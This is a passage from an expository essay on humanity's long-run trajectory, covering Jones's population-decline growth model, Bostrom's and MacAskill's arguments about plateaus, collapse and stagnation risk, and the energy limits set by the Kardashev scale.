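(1 + (1 − *φ*)*g*/*η*)^(1/(1 − *φ*))

and then stop. The table assumes that *g* and *η* are both 1%:

| Years from now | Population left | Living standards if *φ* = −2 | Living standards if *φ* = 1 |
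|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1.43 times today's | 1.88 times today's |
| 200 | 14% | 1.53 times | 2.37 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.58 times | 2.70 times |
| No limit | 0% | 1.59 times | 2.72 times |

With a constant population, technology would rise without limit in both cases. It levels off here because each generation has fewer people to make discoveries. If people also forgot a fixed share of their knowledge each year, living standards would fall.

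This plateau can't last either. A population of 8 billion that shrinks by 1% a year falls below a million in about 900 years. In Jones's model, if a society waits until productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year before it encourages larger families, even the best policy can no longer restore lasting growth.

Jones presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, and mentions that AI could produce enough ideas to keep growth going. His result depends on a link between population and progress, which AI systems that do research would weaken.

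### Bostrom's doubts about a permanent plateau

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition, for example one with much longer lives or much greater intelligence. He thinks that the longer the period considered, the less likely humanity is to stay at a plateau or keep collapsing and recovering.

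Vinge's wheel would need a cause that brings down every advanced civilisation but never kills everyone. If each turn has even a 5% chance of ending in extinction or escape, the wheel has about an 8% chance of still turning after 50 turns, and about 0.6% after 100. It could turn forever only if the chance of extinction or escape on each turn kept shrinking towards zero.

Bostrom also argues that a complexity limit would cause a permanent plateau only if the next technologies were huge systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or from parts tested separately. Many hard steps would not be enough, because people could take them one by one, given enough time. The barrier would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology and AI, and he considers that unlikely.

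Bostrom's reply about hard steps assumes that steps already taken require no further effort. In Mesoudi's simulation, however, every generation has to relearn all the earlier steps, and more time doesn't help with that. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if people can keep making learning easier or dividing up the knowledge.

People might also decide to stop technological progress. Bostrom replies that every country and underground group would have to stop too, and that their successors would have to keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. To enforce this, a government would probably need surveillance or mind control so advanced that the technology itself would transform human life.

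### Is it dangerous to stand still?

William MacAskill, another philosopher, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even temporary stagnation is dangerous. A society might get stuck when it knows how to engineer diseases but not yet how to defend itself against them. He compares such a society to a climber who stops halfway up a cliff and is in more danger there than at the top.

Suppose such a society has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year. If it develops good defences within a century, it has a 90% chance of surviving until then. If it is stuck for a thousand years, the chance falls to 37%, and after ten thousand years it is less than one in 20,000.

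But progress can also be dangerous, because it may produce new weapons before new defences. If a century of fast progress raises the yearly risk to 1%, the chance of surviving that century is also 37%, the same as for a thousand years of stagnation. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on whether the technologies that a stagnant civilisation fails to develop would make the world safer. People at a plateau might also reduce the risk without new technology, for instance by agreeing to destroy their nuclear weapons.

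MacAskill thinks people would probably rebuild civilisation after a collapse, but he worries about fuel. The first industrial societies had easy-to-reach coal, much of which is now gone. A later recovery might lack the kind of luck that Tainter saw in Europe's rise.

### The plateau that physics sets

A Singularity would have to level off as well. Bostrom uses the term *technological maturity* for a state in which a civilisation can do nearly everything that is physically possible. Energy shows how far away that might be. Astronomers often rank civilisations on the Kardashev scale, which Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, gives in these steps. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the last column assumes that this grows by 2% a year:

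| Level | Power in watts | Years until people reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, a planet's energy | 10^16 | 310 |
| Type II, a star's energy | 10^26 | 1,480 |
| Type III, a galaxy's energy | 10^36 | 2,640 |

The last date is impossible, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nothing can travel faster than light. Exponential growth in energy use therefore has to end within a few thousand years, whatever kind of mind is in charge. On Earth, heat would end it sooner, because nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. An extra 10^16 watts from nuclear fusion would warm the planet by about 5°C. More efficient machines would delay reaching these limits but not remove them.

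Corbet thinks civilisations level off far below Type II. He suggests that astronomers have found no signs of aliens because the galaxy's civilisations, though perhaps numerous, all have technology only moderately better than ours and little interest in exploring further. The lack of signs fits this idea, but it would also fit a galaxy in which civilisations are extremely rare or soon destroy themselves. His evidence that progress is already slowing includes the disputed decline in disruptive papers and patents. He also notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, which may show only that people are using energy more efficiently.

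A high plateau might be more stable than a low one. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation guided by superintelligence and spread over several solar systems could expect to survive much longer, provided it survived creating that superintelligence. No disaster on one planet could end it. Vinge's programmers, by contrast, would have only the Earth and the defences they already had.

Both futures may thus end in a plateau, but at very different levels and with different minds. A human brain needs 20 watts. At that rate, the power people use today could run a trillion minds, and the output of a star could run five trillion times as many.
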